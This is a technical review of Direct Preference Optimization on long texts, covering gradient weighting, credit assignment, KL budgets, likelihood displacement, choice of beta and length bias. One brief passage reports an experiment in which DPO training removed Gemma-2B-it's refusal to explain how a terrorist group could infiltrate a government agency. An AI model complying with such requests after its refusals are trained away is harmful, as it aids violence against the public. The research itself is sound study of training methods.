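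Pairs that differ only in an edited passage avoid most of the noise. The tokens before the edit are identical in both texts, so their gradients cancel exactly. The tokens after it are also the same, but they follow slightly different text, so their gradients cancel only approximately. Huang and colleagues built pairs of this form, each with a single planted error, to test judges rather than train a policy.

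### Long pairs in a mixed batch

Developers usually average the gradient over a batch of pairs. All pairs start with equal weight, but a pair of long texts contributes many more terms to the sum. Suppose a batch has 31 pairs of 300-token texts and one pair of 20,000-token texts. If the gradients of individual tokens point in unrelated directions, the long pair's gradient is about 8.2 times as large as a short pair's, while the combined gradient of the 31 short pairs is 5.6 times as large. If all the gradients point the same way, the figures are 67 and 31, so the long pair outweighs all the others combined in both cases.

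Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *S2T-RLHF* about reinforcement learning with one reward at the end of each response. They argue that the expected squared size of the gradient grows at least linearly with length if the reward pushes all tokens in the same direction, the tokens' individual contributions do not vanish and the correlations between those contributions are not negative. They add that larger gradients make training more sensitive to variations in length but do not by themselves encourage longer outputs. The argument applies only partly to DPO, because DPO subtracts one text's gradient from the other's, which cancels whatever the two have in common.

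A long pair's dominance should also be brief. Let $g$ be the bracket in the gradient at the start of this section. After a small step of plain gradient descent on one pair, with learning rate $\eta$, the margin has increased by about

$$\Delta m\approx\eta\,\beta^2\,\sigma(-m)\,\lVert g\rVert^2$$

The size of $g$ determines how much a long pair influences the update, and the square of that size determines how fast the pair saturates. Long pairs should therefore largely determine the first updates and contribute little to later ones, which should depend mainly on the short pairs.

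Gradient clipping and Adam, the usual optimiser, would not correct the imbalance between long and short pairs within a batch. Clipping scales down the whole update when it is too large, so the contributions of the short pairs shrink along with that of the long one. Adam adjusts the step for each parameter according to the size of recent gradients, but it uses the combined gradient of the batch and cannot adjust each pair separately. Grouping pairs of similar length would avoid the imbalance within each batch.

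### Whether DPO can find the decisive tokens

Even with uniform weights, DPO could learn which word choices lead to rejected texts. A spam filter trained on whole emails can similarly learn which words are suspicious, because those words recur in spam and are rare elsewhere. Reinforcement learning researchers use the term *credit assignment* for attributing an overall result to the individual steps that caused it.

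In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues show what perfect credit assignment would look like. Let $s_t$ be the prompt plus the text before token $t$, and $r(s_t,y_t)$ the reward for that token alone. $V^*(s_t)$ is the highest expected reward for the rest of the text, after subtracting the KL penalty. The best policy then satisfies

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}=r(s_t,y_t)+V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t)$$

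The log-ratio of a token thus measures how much that token raises or lowers the value of the partial text. When the log-ratios are summed over a whole text, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the total reward minus the value at the prompt. The value at the prompt then drops out of the margin, just as $\beta\log Z(x)$ does in the original derivation. Rafailov and colleagues prove that any preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model with summed token rewards can be represented in this form.

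Suppose a story scores 1 if its plot works and 0 if it does not, and a single word in the second chapter determines whether the plot works. The reference model is equally likely to write the good word and the bad one. With beta at 0.1, the value just before that word is $0.1\log(0.5e^{10}+0.5)\approx0.93$. The good word then has an implicit reward of about 0.07 and the bad word one of about −0.93, while every other token has an implicit reward of zero. The best policy chooses the good word with odds of about 22,000 to 1 and otherwise matches the reference model. The length of the story does not affect these values, so there is no dilution in this ideal case.

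The evidence that real training comes close to this ideal is mostly qualitative. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, with DPO on the Reddit summaries. In one test, they introduced two errors into a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changing the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the position from entry-level to management. The trained model's implicit rewards changed at the tokens with the errors, including the second error even though it came after the first, and stayed about the same elsewhere.

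A search experiment gives the formula some indirect support. If the formula holds, searching for the most probable text under the DPO policy is the same as searching for the text with the highest reward. Tracking five candidate summaries during generation raised win rates by 10–15% over ordinary generation. With more candidates, the summaries became much longer and win rates fell, which Rafailov and colleagues interpret as a sign of over-optimising the learned reward.

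The theory describes the best possible policy, but how close training gets to it depends on the data. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that the DPO loss does not determine how a policy distributes probability over responses that cannot appear in the training data. If a policy minimises the loss, so does any policy that scales the probabilities of all the responses that can appear by a common factor and distributes the remaining probability over the others in any way.

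DPO on long texts relies on training on one text also changing the probability of similar texts, because a policy will almost never reproduce a 20,000-token training text. This generalisation is possible because a language model's predictions for similar contexts depend on the same parameters. When Kim and colleagues took one gradient step on a single pair, the probability of a response similar in meaning to the chosen one also rose noticeably.

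DPO cannot separate the effects of individual choices if the good ones usually occur together in the dataset. It needs data in which the choices vary independently, and long texts supply far fewer labels per token. A pair of average Reddit summaries has about 73 tokens for its one label, while a pair of 20,000-token texts has 40,000. Thirty independent two-way decisions about plot or argument allow more than a billion different texts. LongDPO and Autoregressive DPO address this problem by working with passages rather than only with whole texts.

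### Giving tokens different weights

Several researchers have changed the DPO loss to work at the level of tokens. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) noticed that DPO moves the policy away from the reference model faster on rejected responses than on chosen ones, and introduced TDPO in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*. At every position in a response, TDPO calculates the KL divergence between the two models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary, then adds up these divergences. It multiplies the rejected total minus the chosen total by beta and subtracts the result from the margin. TDPO still gives every token's log-ratio the same weight and does not try to identify the tokens that decided a preference.

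Zeng and colleagues tested TDPO on film reviews, the Anthropic dialogues and MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions for which they limited answers to 512 new tokens. On the dialogues, the better of two TDPO versions reached 67.3% accuracy, measured against the dataset's chosen responses, compared with 59.4% for DPO. Its outputs were also more varied, with an entropy of 4.9 compared with 3.2 for DPO. Zhu and colleagues later found little difference between the two methods. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, TDPO won 30.2% of comparisons on Arena-Hard and DPO won 30.4%.

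TGDPO, Zhu and colleagues' method, does assign credit to individual tokens. It first trains an ordinary DPO model and computes that model's implicit reward $\hat r_t$ for each token. In a second training run, each token's log-ratio gets a weight of $1+\alpha\hat r_t$ in the chosen response and $1-\alpha\hat r_t$ in the rejected one, where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Tokens with a positive implicit reward therefore count for more in chosen responses and less in rejected ones.

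With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, TGDPO scored 43.9% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 41.7% for DPO, and 34.3% on Arena-Hard, compared with 30.4%. It kept these scores when training continued until the loss converged. The largest gain on AlpacaEval 2 was 6.2 points, for a model with 3 billion parameters. The maximum sequence length was again 2,048 tokens.

The weights may not account for these gains. The 8-billion-parameter run used $\alpha=0.5$ and rewards from a DPO model with a beta of 0.01. The published formula would give a weight of only 1.005 to a chosen token whose probability that DPO model had multiplied by $e$. Adjustments this small seem unlikely to produce a gain of several points, so another difference between the runs may have contributed. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the same token would get a weight of 1.2, which is a more plausible cause.

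On long texts, TGDPO would inherit the first DPO model's problems. If that model had spread its changes evenly over 20,000 tokens, at 0.0005 nats each, even the stronger settings would give weights of about 1.0001, and the second run would be almost identical to plain DPO. The method could help only if the first model had already learned which tokens matter, perhaps from shorter texts.

A simpler approach sets the weights by position. In *Earlier Tokens Contribute More*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) multiply the log-ratio of token $t$ by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ slightly below 1, so that later tokens count for less. They had compared three open models before and after plain DPO and found that the models' predictions changed most at the beginning of a response. They also found that models become more confident as a response goes on, giving later tokens probabilities of up to 0.9. The two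 findings are consistent, because DPO's gradient for a token shrinks as the token's probability approaches 1.

The best value of $\gamma$ was 0.98. With Gemma-2-9B and pairs made from the model's own responses, this value raised the Arena-Hard win rate from 56.7% to 66.4%. Four human evaluators compared 200 of this model's answers to AlpacaEval 2 questions with those of a plain DPO model. They preferred the new model's answer 116 times and the DPO model's 48 times. Values of $\gamma$ above 1, which emphasise later tokens, gave worse results than plain DPO. Shao and colleagues also report reduced length bias, so part of the gain may come from that rather than from better credit assignment.

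Shao and colleagues capped responses at 2,048 tokens, and their best setting, $\gamma=0.98$, does not carry over to much longer ones. With that setting, the weights add up to about 50 however long the text is, and the first 228 tokens account for 99% of the total. Training on a 20,000-token report would in effect be training on its first 170 words or so, and a contradiction in the middle would have no measurable effect. For the weight to halve only by the 10,000th token, $\gamma$ would have to be about 0.99993, which for a short answer is almost the same as plain DPO. Shao and colleagues also tried a power-law decay, which falls more slowly and so would leave more weight on later passages. It scored even higher on Arena-Hard, at 71.2%, but produced longer answers.

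In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen and colleagues argue that dividing a noisy whole-response reward among single tokens can amplify its errors. Their method first divides the reward among sentences, then makes limited adjustments within each sentence. To estimate a sentence's influence, they delete single words from it and measure how the reward model's score changes. In their reinforcement learning experiments on the Anthropic dialogues, adjusting rewards only by token made early training less stable at high learning rates, while dividing them only by sentence kept it comparatively stable. GPT-4o-mini preferred the combined method in 53% of comparisons and standard RLHF in 36.5%. A sentence or paragraph may also be a sensible unit for assigning credit in long-form DPO, but these experiments tested neither DPO nor long texts.

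### Experiments that vary length

A literature search found no DPO experiment that varies only text length. The closest is in *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026), a study of training small models on a larger model's solutions to mathematics problems. The study repeats every mathematics DPO run with the maximum sequence length raised from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens and the other settings unchanged. When DPO was the only training stage, results got worse, especially for the Qwen models and LFM2.5-1.2B. When DPO followed SFT, results stayed about the same, except for Qwen2.5-1.5B in one of the two teacher settings.

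The decline could come from settings, such as beta or the learning rate, that suited shorter sequences but not longer ones. It could also come from the data, since a higher limit changes which solutions, or which parts of them, the model sees. A cleaner test would use the same prompts at several lengths and retune beta at each length. It would be run once with a fixed number of planted flaws and once with a fixed number per thousand tokens. If the noise calculation is right, adding length should make the flaws harder to learn from when their total is fixed and easier when their number per thousand tokens is fixed.

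## What the reference model restrains as texts grow longer

Beta sets a price on every nat by which the policy departs from the reference model, and a long text has many more places to depart than a short one. Over whole responses, the KL divergence between the two models is the sum of their divergences at each position, averaged over texts that the policy writes:

$$\mathrm{KL}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big]\right]$$

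If the policy drifts from the reference model by 0.01 nats per token, the total drift is 3 nats for a 300-token answer and 200 nats for a 20,000-token report. With beta at 0.1, the penalties are 0.3 and 20 units of reward. The reward does not grow in proportion to length, because a judge gives one verdict per text. To offset the 20-unit penalty under the Bradley-Terry model, the judge would have to prefer the report to the reference model's version with odds of about 485 million to one.

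### A fixed budget for a longer text

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove that if reward scores stay between $-R$ and $R$, the best RLHF policy diverges from the reference model by at most $2R/\beta$. This bound does not depend on the text's length. For scores between −5 and 5 and a beta of 0.1, it is 100 nats, which averages 0.33 nats per token over 300 tokens and 0.005 over 20,000. If training reaches the optimum, the limit per token at a fixed beta is therefore about 67 times tighter for the longer text.

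Some improvements fit easily into this budget. Settling an even two-way choice uses at most $\log 2\approx0.69$ nats, so thirty choices about plot or argument use at most 21 nats, or 2.1 units of reward, however long the text is. A change of style affects every page, so it uses more nats as the number of pages grows. If readers value good style equally in a short text and a long one, the optimal policy will change the style of the long one less.

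Models become more confident as a response goes on, as *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) also reports, so real drift is unlikely to be constant. A drift rate measured on short answers may not hold late in a long text.

### What the loss leaves unrestrained

The budget applies to the RLHF objective, but the DPO loss is computed only on the texts in the dataset. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, prove that the same loss also follows from an altered RLHF problem, in which the penalty covers only those texts. Minimising the loss is therefore equally consistent with the original problem and with the altered one, which leaves all texts outside the dataset unpenalised.

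Song and colleagues illustrate the danger with three possible responses, the third of which has zero probability under the reference model. A policy can give the first two slightly less probability than they should have and give the rest to the third. Its implicit rewards on the first two are then almost exactly right, but its KL divergence from the reference model is infinite.

A real language model gives every text some probability, so its divergence stays finite, but the theoretical guarantee is still of little use. Song and colleagues' bound on DPO's shortfall grows in proportion to the largest possible ratio of a policy's probability for a text to the reference model's. If the reference model gives each token a probability of one half, a 300-token text has a probability of about $10^{-90}$ and a 20,000-token text one of about $10^{-6021}$. The ratio can therefore reach about $10^{90}$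 for the shorter text and $10^{6021}$ for the longer one. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that in practice a fixed dataset can hardly cover enough responses for the strongest models.

Measured drift is large even on very short texts. Song and colleagues trained two small Pythia models with DPO on the Reddit summaries, with outputs of at most 53 tokens. The divergence on the models' own summaries was 45 nats for the 1.4-billion-parameter model and 69 nats for the 2.8-billion-parameter one. The larger model therefore drifted by at least 1.3 nats per token, more than a hundred times the rate assumed above.

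To limit divergence from the reference model, HyPO keeps the DPO loss and adds a KL penalty estimated on texts that the policy writes during training, which need no preference labels. HyPO cut the divergence to 27 and 49 nats and raised the GPT-4-judged win rates from 42.2% to 46.4% and from 44.4% to 50.5%. For 20,000-token outputs, the policy would have to write complete drafts throughout training, so HyPO would lose much of DPO's computational advantage over reinforcement learning.

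Small departures can also compound, because each token becomes part of the context for the next. If every token carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of leading the policy into a context unlike its training data, the chance that this happens at least once is 3% in 300 tokens and 86% in 20,000. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a related failure in reinforcement learning for reasoning. In baseline training, 10.7% of outputs ran too long, partly because errors accumulated until the model repeated the same tokens. DPO's loss directly penalises such failures only if they appear in a rejected text, though whether DPO makes them more common in long prose is a separate question.

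### Why both probabilities can fall

The probabilities of all texts sum to one, so when training raises the probability of unseen texts, it must lower the probability of others. These often include the chosen response, an effect known as likelihood displacement. This can happen because the DPO loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses. With beta at 0.1, log-ratios of +15 for the chosen response and −15 for the rejected one give a margin of 3, and so do −185 and −215.

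A single training step shows one way in which it happens. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. A small step of size $\eta$ on one pair changes the log-probability of the chosen response by about

$$\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big(\lVert g_w\rVert^2-g_w\cdot g_l\big)$$

If the responses are similar, lowering the probability of the rejected one also lowers that of the chosen one. The chosen response's probability falls overall when the overlap between the two responses' gradients, $g_w\cdot g_l$, exceeds $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$, which is possible only if the rejected response has the larger gradient. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, measured this overlap on UltraFeedback, a dataset of chat answers rated by GPT-4, and found it positive for 71.4% of the test pairs. In one pair they quote, both answers are the single word "Female".

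Some of the fall is unavoidable. If the reference model wrote both responses, as in the original recipe, the average log-ratio over fresh samples equals $-\mathrm{KL}[\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta]$, which is negative whenever the two models differ. This divergence adds up over tokens. At 0.01 nats per token, a 20,000-token text loses 200 nats on average, while a margin of 3 requires a gap of only 30 nats between the responses. Centring this gap on −200 gives the log-ratios of −185 and −215 above. In a 300-token answer with the same drift per token and the same margin, the chosen response would have a log-ratio of +12. A large drop in the total log-probability of a long chosen text may therefore be harmless, and the change per token is a better warning sign.

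Displacement can even be useful when the dataset contains no very good response. Song and colleagues give an example with three responses that start out equally likely. In the model's representation, the second lies halfway between the first and the third, and the dataset prefers the second to the first. Training can change their probabilities from 33% each to 9%, 24% and 67%, so the preferred response becomes less likely and the third, which nobody labelled, becomes more likely. This is the right result only if the third response is the best.

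*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) recounts an earlier experiment in which Gemma-2B-it at first refused to explain how a terrorist organisation could infiltrate a government agency. DPO moved probability away from refusals, and the trained model complied.

### How far the chosen responses fall

Yang and colleagues measured the perplexity of ordinary DPO and their own variant on the chosen responses in UltraFeedback's test set. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average negative log-probability per token, so it is lower when the model assigns the text a higher probability. It was 19.0 for the DPO model and 4.5 for their variant, a difference of about 1.4 nats per token.

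Pipano and colleagues tracked the probability of individual responses while training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries for four epochs, or passes through the data. Among chosen responses that became less probable in the first epoch, 99.63% became less probable again in each of the next three. The model's win rate against its own starting point fell from 51.8% after one epoch to 34.7% after four. The pattern was much weaker for a small Qwen model trained on UltraFeedback, where 35.57% of such responses became less probable in every later epoch. Both runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

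The fall is very uneven within a response. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, examined the log-ratio of each token after DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Most lay between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest value in a response was typically around −10, meaning the token had become about 22,000 times less likely. Im and colleagues argue that most tokens contribute little to the fall, which is why DPO can improve a model's writing while lowering the probability of good responses. A few such extreme tokens would barely affect the average in a long text, so a developer should also check the extreme values.

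All these measurements come from summaries and chat answers. The results could differ for texts of 10,000 words, especially because two independently written drafts share less wording than two short answers to a factual question.

### Remedies and their dependence on length

The most obvious remedy is to add an SFT term that directly raises the probability of the chosen response. Another, called DPOP, adds a penalty whenever that response becomes less likely than it is under the reference model. Im and colleagues compared both with their own method, N-DPO, which averages over tokens and penalises changes in the combined probability of the chosen and rejected responses. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent, corrected for answer length.

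| Training | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | OLMo-7B-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2 | 18.8 | 4.5 |
| DPO | 23.7 | 21.7 | 9.0 |
| DPO with SFT term | 20.1 | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| DPOP | 18.2 | 15.9 | 4.4 |
| N-DPO | 25.5 | 25.0 | 9.9 |

All three models did worse with the SFT term than with plain DPO, and two did worse than with no training. The term did raise Mistral's average on knowledge and reasoning tests by 3.9 points, while plain DPO lowered it by 2.8. The chosen responses may partly explain the poor results. Geng and colleagues found that SFT on responses no better than a model's own can do harm, and UltraFeedback's answers come from older models. The term may be more useful for long writing, where the chosen text can come from a much better writer.

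An SFT term also needs retuning as texts grow longer. With beta at 0.1, the DPO gradient initially gives each chosen token a weight of 0.05. An SFT term averaged over the response adds 1/300 per token in a 300-token answer but only 1/20,000 in a 20,000-token text, so its strength relative to the DPO term falls from about one fifteenth to one thousandth.

Yang and colleagues' variant, DPO-Shift, multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by a factor $f$ slightly below 1. If both log-ratios fall by $c$ nats, the margin shrinks by $\beta(1-f)c$, whereas under DPO it would stay the same. Smaller factors keep the chosen responses more likely but make the model less accurate at ranking the pairs. The perplexity of 4.5 came from $f=0.95$, yet this setting scored no higher than DPO on MT-Bench for either of the two models tested. A factor of 0.9 raised Llama 3-8B's score from 6.51 to 6.74.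 Setting the factor above 1, at 1.05, produced unreadable text.

This remedy has a stronger effect on longer texts. With a shared fall of 0.01 nats per token, a beta of 0.1 and an $f$ of 0.95, the margin shrinks by 0.015 for 300 tokens and by 1.0 for 20,000. The same $f$ could therefore have little effect on chat answers but dominate training on reports.

SquaredPO, from Pipano and colleagues, has a more serious problem with long texts. It divides beta by the ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the reference model's, so the penalty becomes stronger as a response becomes less likely. Only 4.21% of the summaries whose probability fell in the first epoch kept falling, and the win rate was still 51.0% after four epochs. But a response with log-ratio $u$ has a score of $\beta u e^{-u}$, which peaks at $u=1$, so any further rise in the chosen text's probability would lower its score.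 One nat is a noticeable change in a summary of 38 tokens, but over 20,000 tokens it is only 0.00005 nats per token, so the method would need a per-token form for long texts.

Developers can also discard the pairs most likely to cause trouble, which are those whose responses have similar internal representations. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* cites evidence that this can work better than an SFT term. With long texts, however, the filter might first discard pairs that differ only in an edited passage, even though those pairs carry the least noise.

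### Choosing beta

In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) tested values of beta from the usual 0.1 downwards on two 7-billion-parameter models trained on UltraFeedback. The scores are again length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Beta | Mistral-7B | Tulu-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 |
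| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | degenerate output |

The best values of beta were five to ten times smaller than the usual one, and performance fell sharply just below them. A smaller beta also made the policy itself better at ranking pairs. The Mistral model gave the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one in 49.5% of validation pairs at a beta of 0.1, and in 70.4% at 0.005. However, the probabilities of a small group of tokens shifted dramatically. Among common tokens, the end-of-text marker was suppressed most, and outputs generally grew longer as beta fell. Liu and colleagues conclude that a constraint on whole sequences does not prevent extreme changes to single tokens.

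A later experiment seems to support much larger values of beta. *Antislop* (2025) trained gemma-3-12b to avoid 1,000 overused expressions, using preferences that concerned only the final token of a passage. A beta of 1.0 reduced output quality by less than 1% but suppressed only 74.7% of the expressions. Values of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.01 reduced quality markedly.

Length could reconcile the two results. A margin of 3 requires a gap of $3/\beta$ nats, or 300 nats when beta is 0.01. That is half a nat per token across two 300-token answers, but 150 nats per token across two single-token answers. To keep the required change per token constant, a beta range of 0.01 to 0.1 at 300 tokens has to fall to 0.00015 to 0.0015 at 20,000. The length-normalised beta of 5 in *Limite 1B* corresponds to an ordinary beta of 0.017 at 300 tokens and 0.00025 at 20,000.

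This scaling is a starting point for tuning beta, and it suits improvements spread across the whole text. With a beta of 0.00015, a margin of 3 requires a gap of 20,000 nats, and the loss doesn't prevent much of that gap from falling on a few tokens. If the preference depends on only a few tokens, a larger beta is safer.

Researchers have since tried to adjust the penalty during training. β-DPO changes beta for each batch according to the margins in it, and TR-DPO periodically replaces the reference model with the current policy. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduces ε-DPO, which adjusts beta separately for each pair. It estimates how clearly the policy would separate the two responses if beta were slightly lower or higher. It lowers beta if separation improves steadily as beta falls, raises it if separation improves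 steadily as beta rises, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The average beta across the batch then becomes the starting value for the next step. Lee and colleagues report better results than β-DPO, TR-DPO and most other variants on chat benchmarks.

None of these three methods sets beta by length. ε-DPO could in principle find a suitable value for long texts, but if each step changed beta by 1%, going from 0.1 to 0.0015 would take more than 400 consecutive reductions. A small dataset of long texts might run out before then.

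### Choosing a reference model or doing without one

The reference model can differ from the policy's starting point. When Liu and colleagues used the stronger Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 as the reference for their Mistral model, the best score rose from 16.25 to 20.25, at a beta of 1.0. Using a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as the reference gave only 15.37. For Tulu-2-7B, which derives from Llama 2, the Llama reference helped slightly, while the Mistral one produced degenerate output at a beta of 0.1 or less. A stronger reference seems to help only when it resembles the policy.

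A reference model unrelated to the starting policy is riskier with long texts. The log-ratios don't start at zero, and an average difference of 0.1 nats per token adds up to 2,000 nats over 20,000 tokens. If the preferred and rejected texts differ in length, part of this offset enters the margin before training begins.

The starting model can also be a poor reference if it has seen only short texts. *LongVPO* (2026) raises this concern about models that answer questions on long videos, where a reference trained on short clips may give unreliable probabilities. A model fine-tuned on short answers could do the same on the fortieth page of a report. Fine-tuning it on long texts before DPO would improve both the policy and the reference. The SFT data also limit how much a model will write.

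Dropping the reference model removes these problems but creates others. Liu and colleagues replaced only the log-ratio in the DPO loss, using the policy's plain log-probability instead. The best score was 12.84, against 16.25 for DPO, and the average output grew to 744 tokens, compared with 359 for DPO and 205 before training. They prove that this version is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a bonus for entropy, or unpredictability, in place of the KL penalty. Total entropy tends to grow with every token, so the bonus may explain part of the added length.

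Leaving out the reference model would matter much more for long drafts. Suppose two drafts differ by 4,300 tokens, about the average gap for LongWriter-8B in VOLTBench, and each token has a log-probability of −1. With beta at 0.1, the initial margin is −430 if the longer draft won and +430 if the shorter one did. The first pair would get full weight in training and the second almost none, so the policy would learn almost entirely from pairs in which the longer text won. Subtracting the reference model's log-probabilities sets both margins to zero at the start. SimPO, the best-known method without a reference model, averages log-probabilities over tokens instead.

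Some reinforcement-learning methods train on long outputs without a reference model. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) describes DAPO, a method for long reasoning that omits the KL penalty because drift from the initial model is acceptable in that setting. But DAPO scores every new output for correctness, so it can penalise a policy that drifts into nonsense, whereas DPO on a fixed set of reports has no such check.

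Offline DPO doesn't need to keep the reference model loaded during training, which weakens the memory argument for dropping it. The texts and the reference model are both fixed, so a developer can compute the reference log-probabilities once, store them and unload the model. For an 8-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter, this frees 16 gigabytes. Storing one four-byte number per token for 10,000 pairs of 20,000-token texts takes 1.6 gigabytes, and plain DPO needs only one total per text. With LoRA, switching off the added weights recovers the starting model, so a second copy isn't needed either.

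Storing the reference model's outputs is impractical for methods that need more than the probability of each written token. ε-DPO uses the reference model's scores for the whole vocabulary. With 128,000 possible tokens and two bytes per score, storing these scores for the same dataset would take about 100 terabytes. HyPO and online DPO need the reference model's probabilities for newly written texts, and TR-DPO changes the reference model, so all three must keep a reference model available.

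Stored reference log-probabilities also have to closely match those the training run would compute. A systematic numerical difference of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 20 nats over a 20,000-token text. When the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, the margin should be zero before the first update, so any other value indicates this error.

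## Why DPO makes answers longer

DPO tends to make a model's answers longer, especially when beta is low. Researchers have documented this many times but still disagree about its cause.

### The first measurements

In the founding study, Park and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia 2.8B on the Anthropic dialogues and the Reddit summaries with beta at 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, then sampled 256 answers from each model. Chosen responses were only about 4 tokens longer than rejected ones in the dialogues and 3 tokens longer in the summaries. The DPO models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data, and longer still as beta fell.

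A longer answer can be a better one, so Park and colleagues also followed a dialogue run with beta at 0.1 through two epochs. Within the first tenth of an epoch, its answers were almost twice as long as the SFT model's, and its win rate, judged by GPT-4, had peaked. After that, only the length and the KL divergence kept rising. Another run, with a penalty on length, improved throughout and finished with a higher win rate, answers about half as long and less than 40% of the divergence.

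Earlier work had found that DPO reaches its best performance within a few hundred steps, and these runs suggest why. Park and colleagues hypothesise that plain DPO quickly learns to write longer answers, which GPT-4 also favours, and then fails to learn subtler qualities.

### Later replications

The effect persists in newer models, though it is usually smaller. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) used MultiPref, a dataset of 30,847 judgments by 227 human annotators. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) and *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) used UltraFeedback. The table gives average output lengths in tokens, on held-out MultiPref prompts for the first paper and on AlpacaEval 2 for the other two.

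| Study | Starting model | Before DPO | After DPO | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrara and colleagues | Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 289 | 385 | 33% |
| Ferrara and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 310 | 378 | 22% |
| Lu and colleagues | Tulu2-13B-SFT | 262 | 372 | 42% |
| Lu and colleagues | Llama3-8B-Instruct | 421 | 422 | 0% |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama2-13B, after SFT | 220 | 266 | 21% |
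| Liu and colleagues | Llama2-13B-Chat | 452 | 487 | 8% |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama3-8B, after SFT | 167 | 235 | 41% |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama3-8B-Instruct | 326 | 393 | 21% |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2-7B, after SFT | 173 | 204 | 18% |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 373 | 437 | 17% |

After DPO, Llama3-8B-Instruct's answers grew no longer in one study but 21% longer in another. Lu and colleagues attribute the stable length to the extensive preference training the model had already received, but that doesn't explain the growth in the other study. The model's answers also differed in length between the studies before DPO, so the two teams probably generated or counted them differently. The change in length also depends on the benchmark. After DPO, Qwen2-7B-Instruct wrote longer answers on AlpacaEval 2 but shorter ones on MT-Bench, where its average fell from 359 tokens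 to 321.

### Biased labels

The simplest explanation is that judges prefer longer answers and DPO learns this from the labels. Raheja and Pochhi explain that if chosen responses are systematically longer, the gradient encourages verbosity. The cleanest evidence is the relabelling test by Geng and colleagues, in which training on GPT-4o's labels lengthened answers by about 200 characters although the texts in the pairs stayed the same.

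It may seem implausible that a gap of 3 or 4 tokens could double the length of an answer. But the best policy multiplies the reference model's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$, so a beta of 0.1 amplifies every reward tenfold. Suppose each extra token adds a small amount $a$ to a response's score, and the lengths of the two responses vary independently with standard deviation $s$. Chosen responses will then be longer than rejected ones by an average of about $as^2$ tokens. If the reference model's lengths follow a normal distribution with the same spread, the reweighting raises their mean by $as^2/\beta$. Therefore

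$$\text{rise in mean length}\approx\frac{\text{mean chosen length}-\text{mean rejected length}}{\beta}$$

For the Reddit summaries, a gap of 2.7 tokens and a beta of 0.1 give a predicted rise of 27 tokens, from about 37 to 64. Dialogue lengths are heavily skewed, and an exponential distribution fits them better. The same calculation then raises the mean from 78 tokens to about 176. Lu and colleagues also trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on both datasets, and the models averaged 54 tokens for summaries and 250 for dialogues. The calculation is crude because it assumes that training reaches the optimum and that the reward rises steadily with length, but it shows that a small bias in the labels could double the length.

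The formula also shows that a dataset can look balanced in length and still make answers longer. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) describes UltraFeedback as almost unbiased in length. But when Liu and colleagues trained on it with a beta of 0.1, their models' answers grew by 31 to 68 tokens. According to the formula, that growth would require a length gap of only 3 to 7 tokens between preferred and rejected answers.

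Ferrara and colleagues tried to separate annotators' bias toward length from their judgment of quality. They call a response long if it has at least 1.5 times as many words as the other response in the pair. Their method adds a term to the margin for annotators' preference for long responses, so the policy no longer has to fit that preference. This removed 45–51% of the lengthening. The rest could come from a real advantage of detailed answers, smaller differences in length that the 1.5 threshold misses, or a cause outside the labels.

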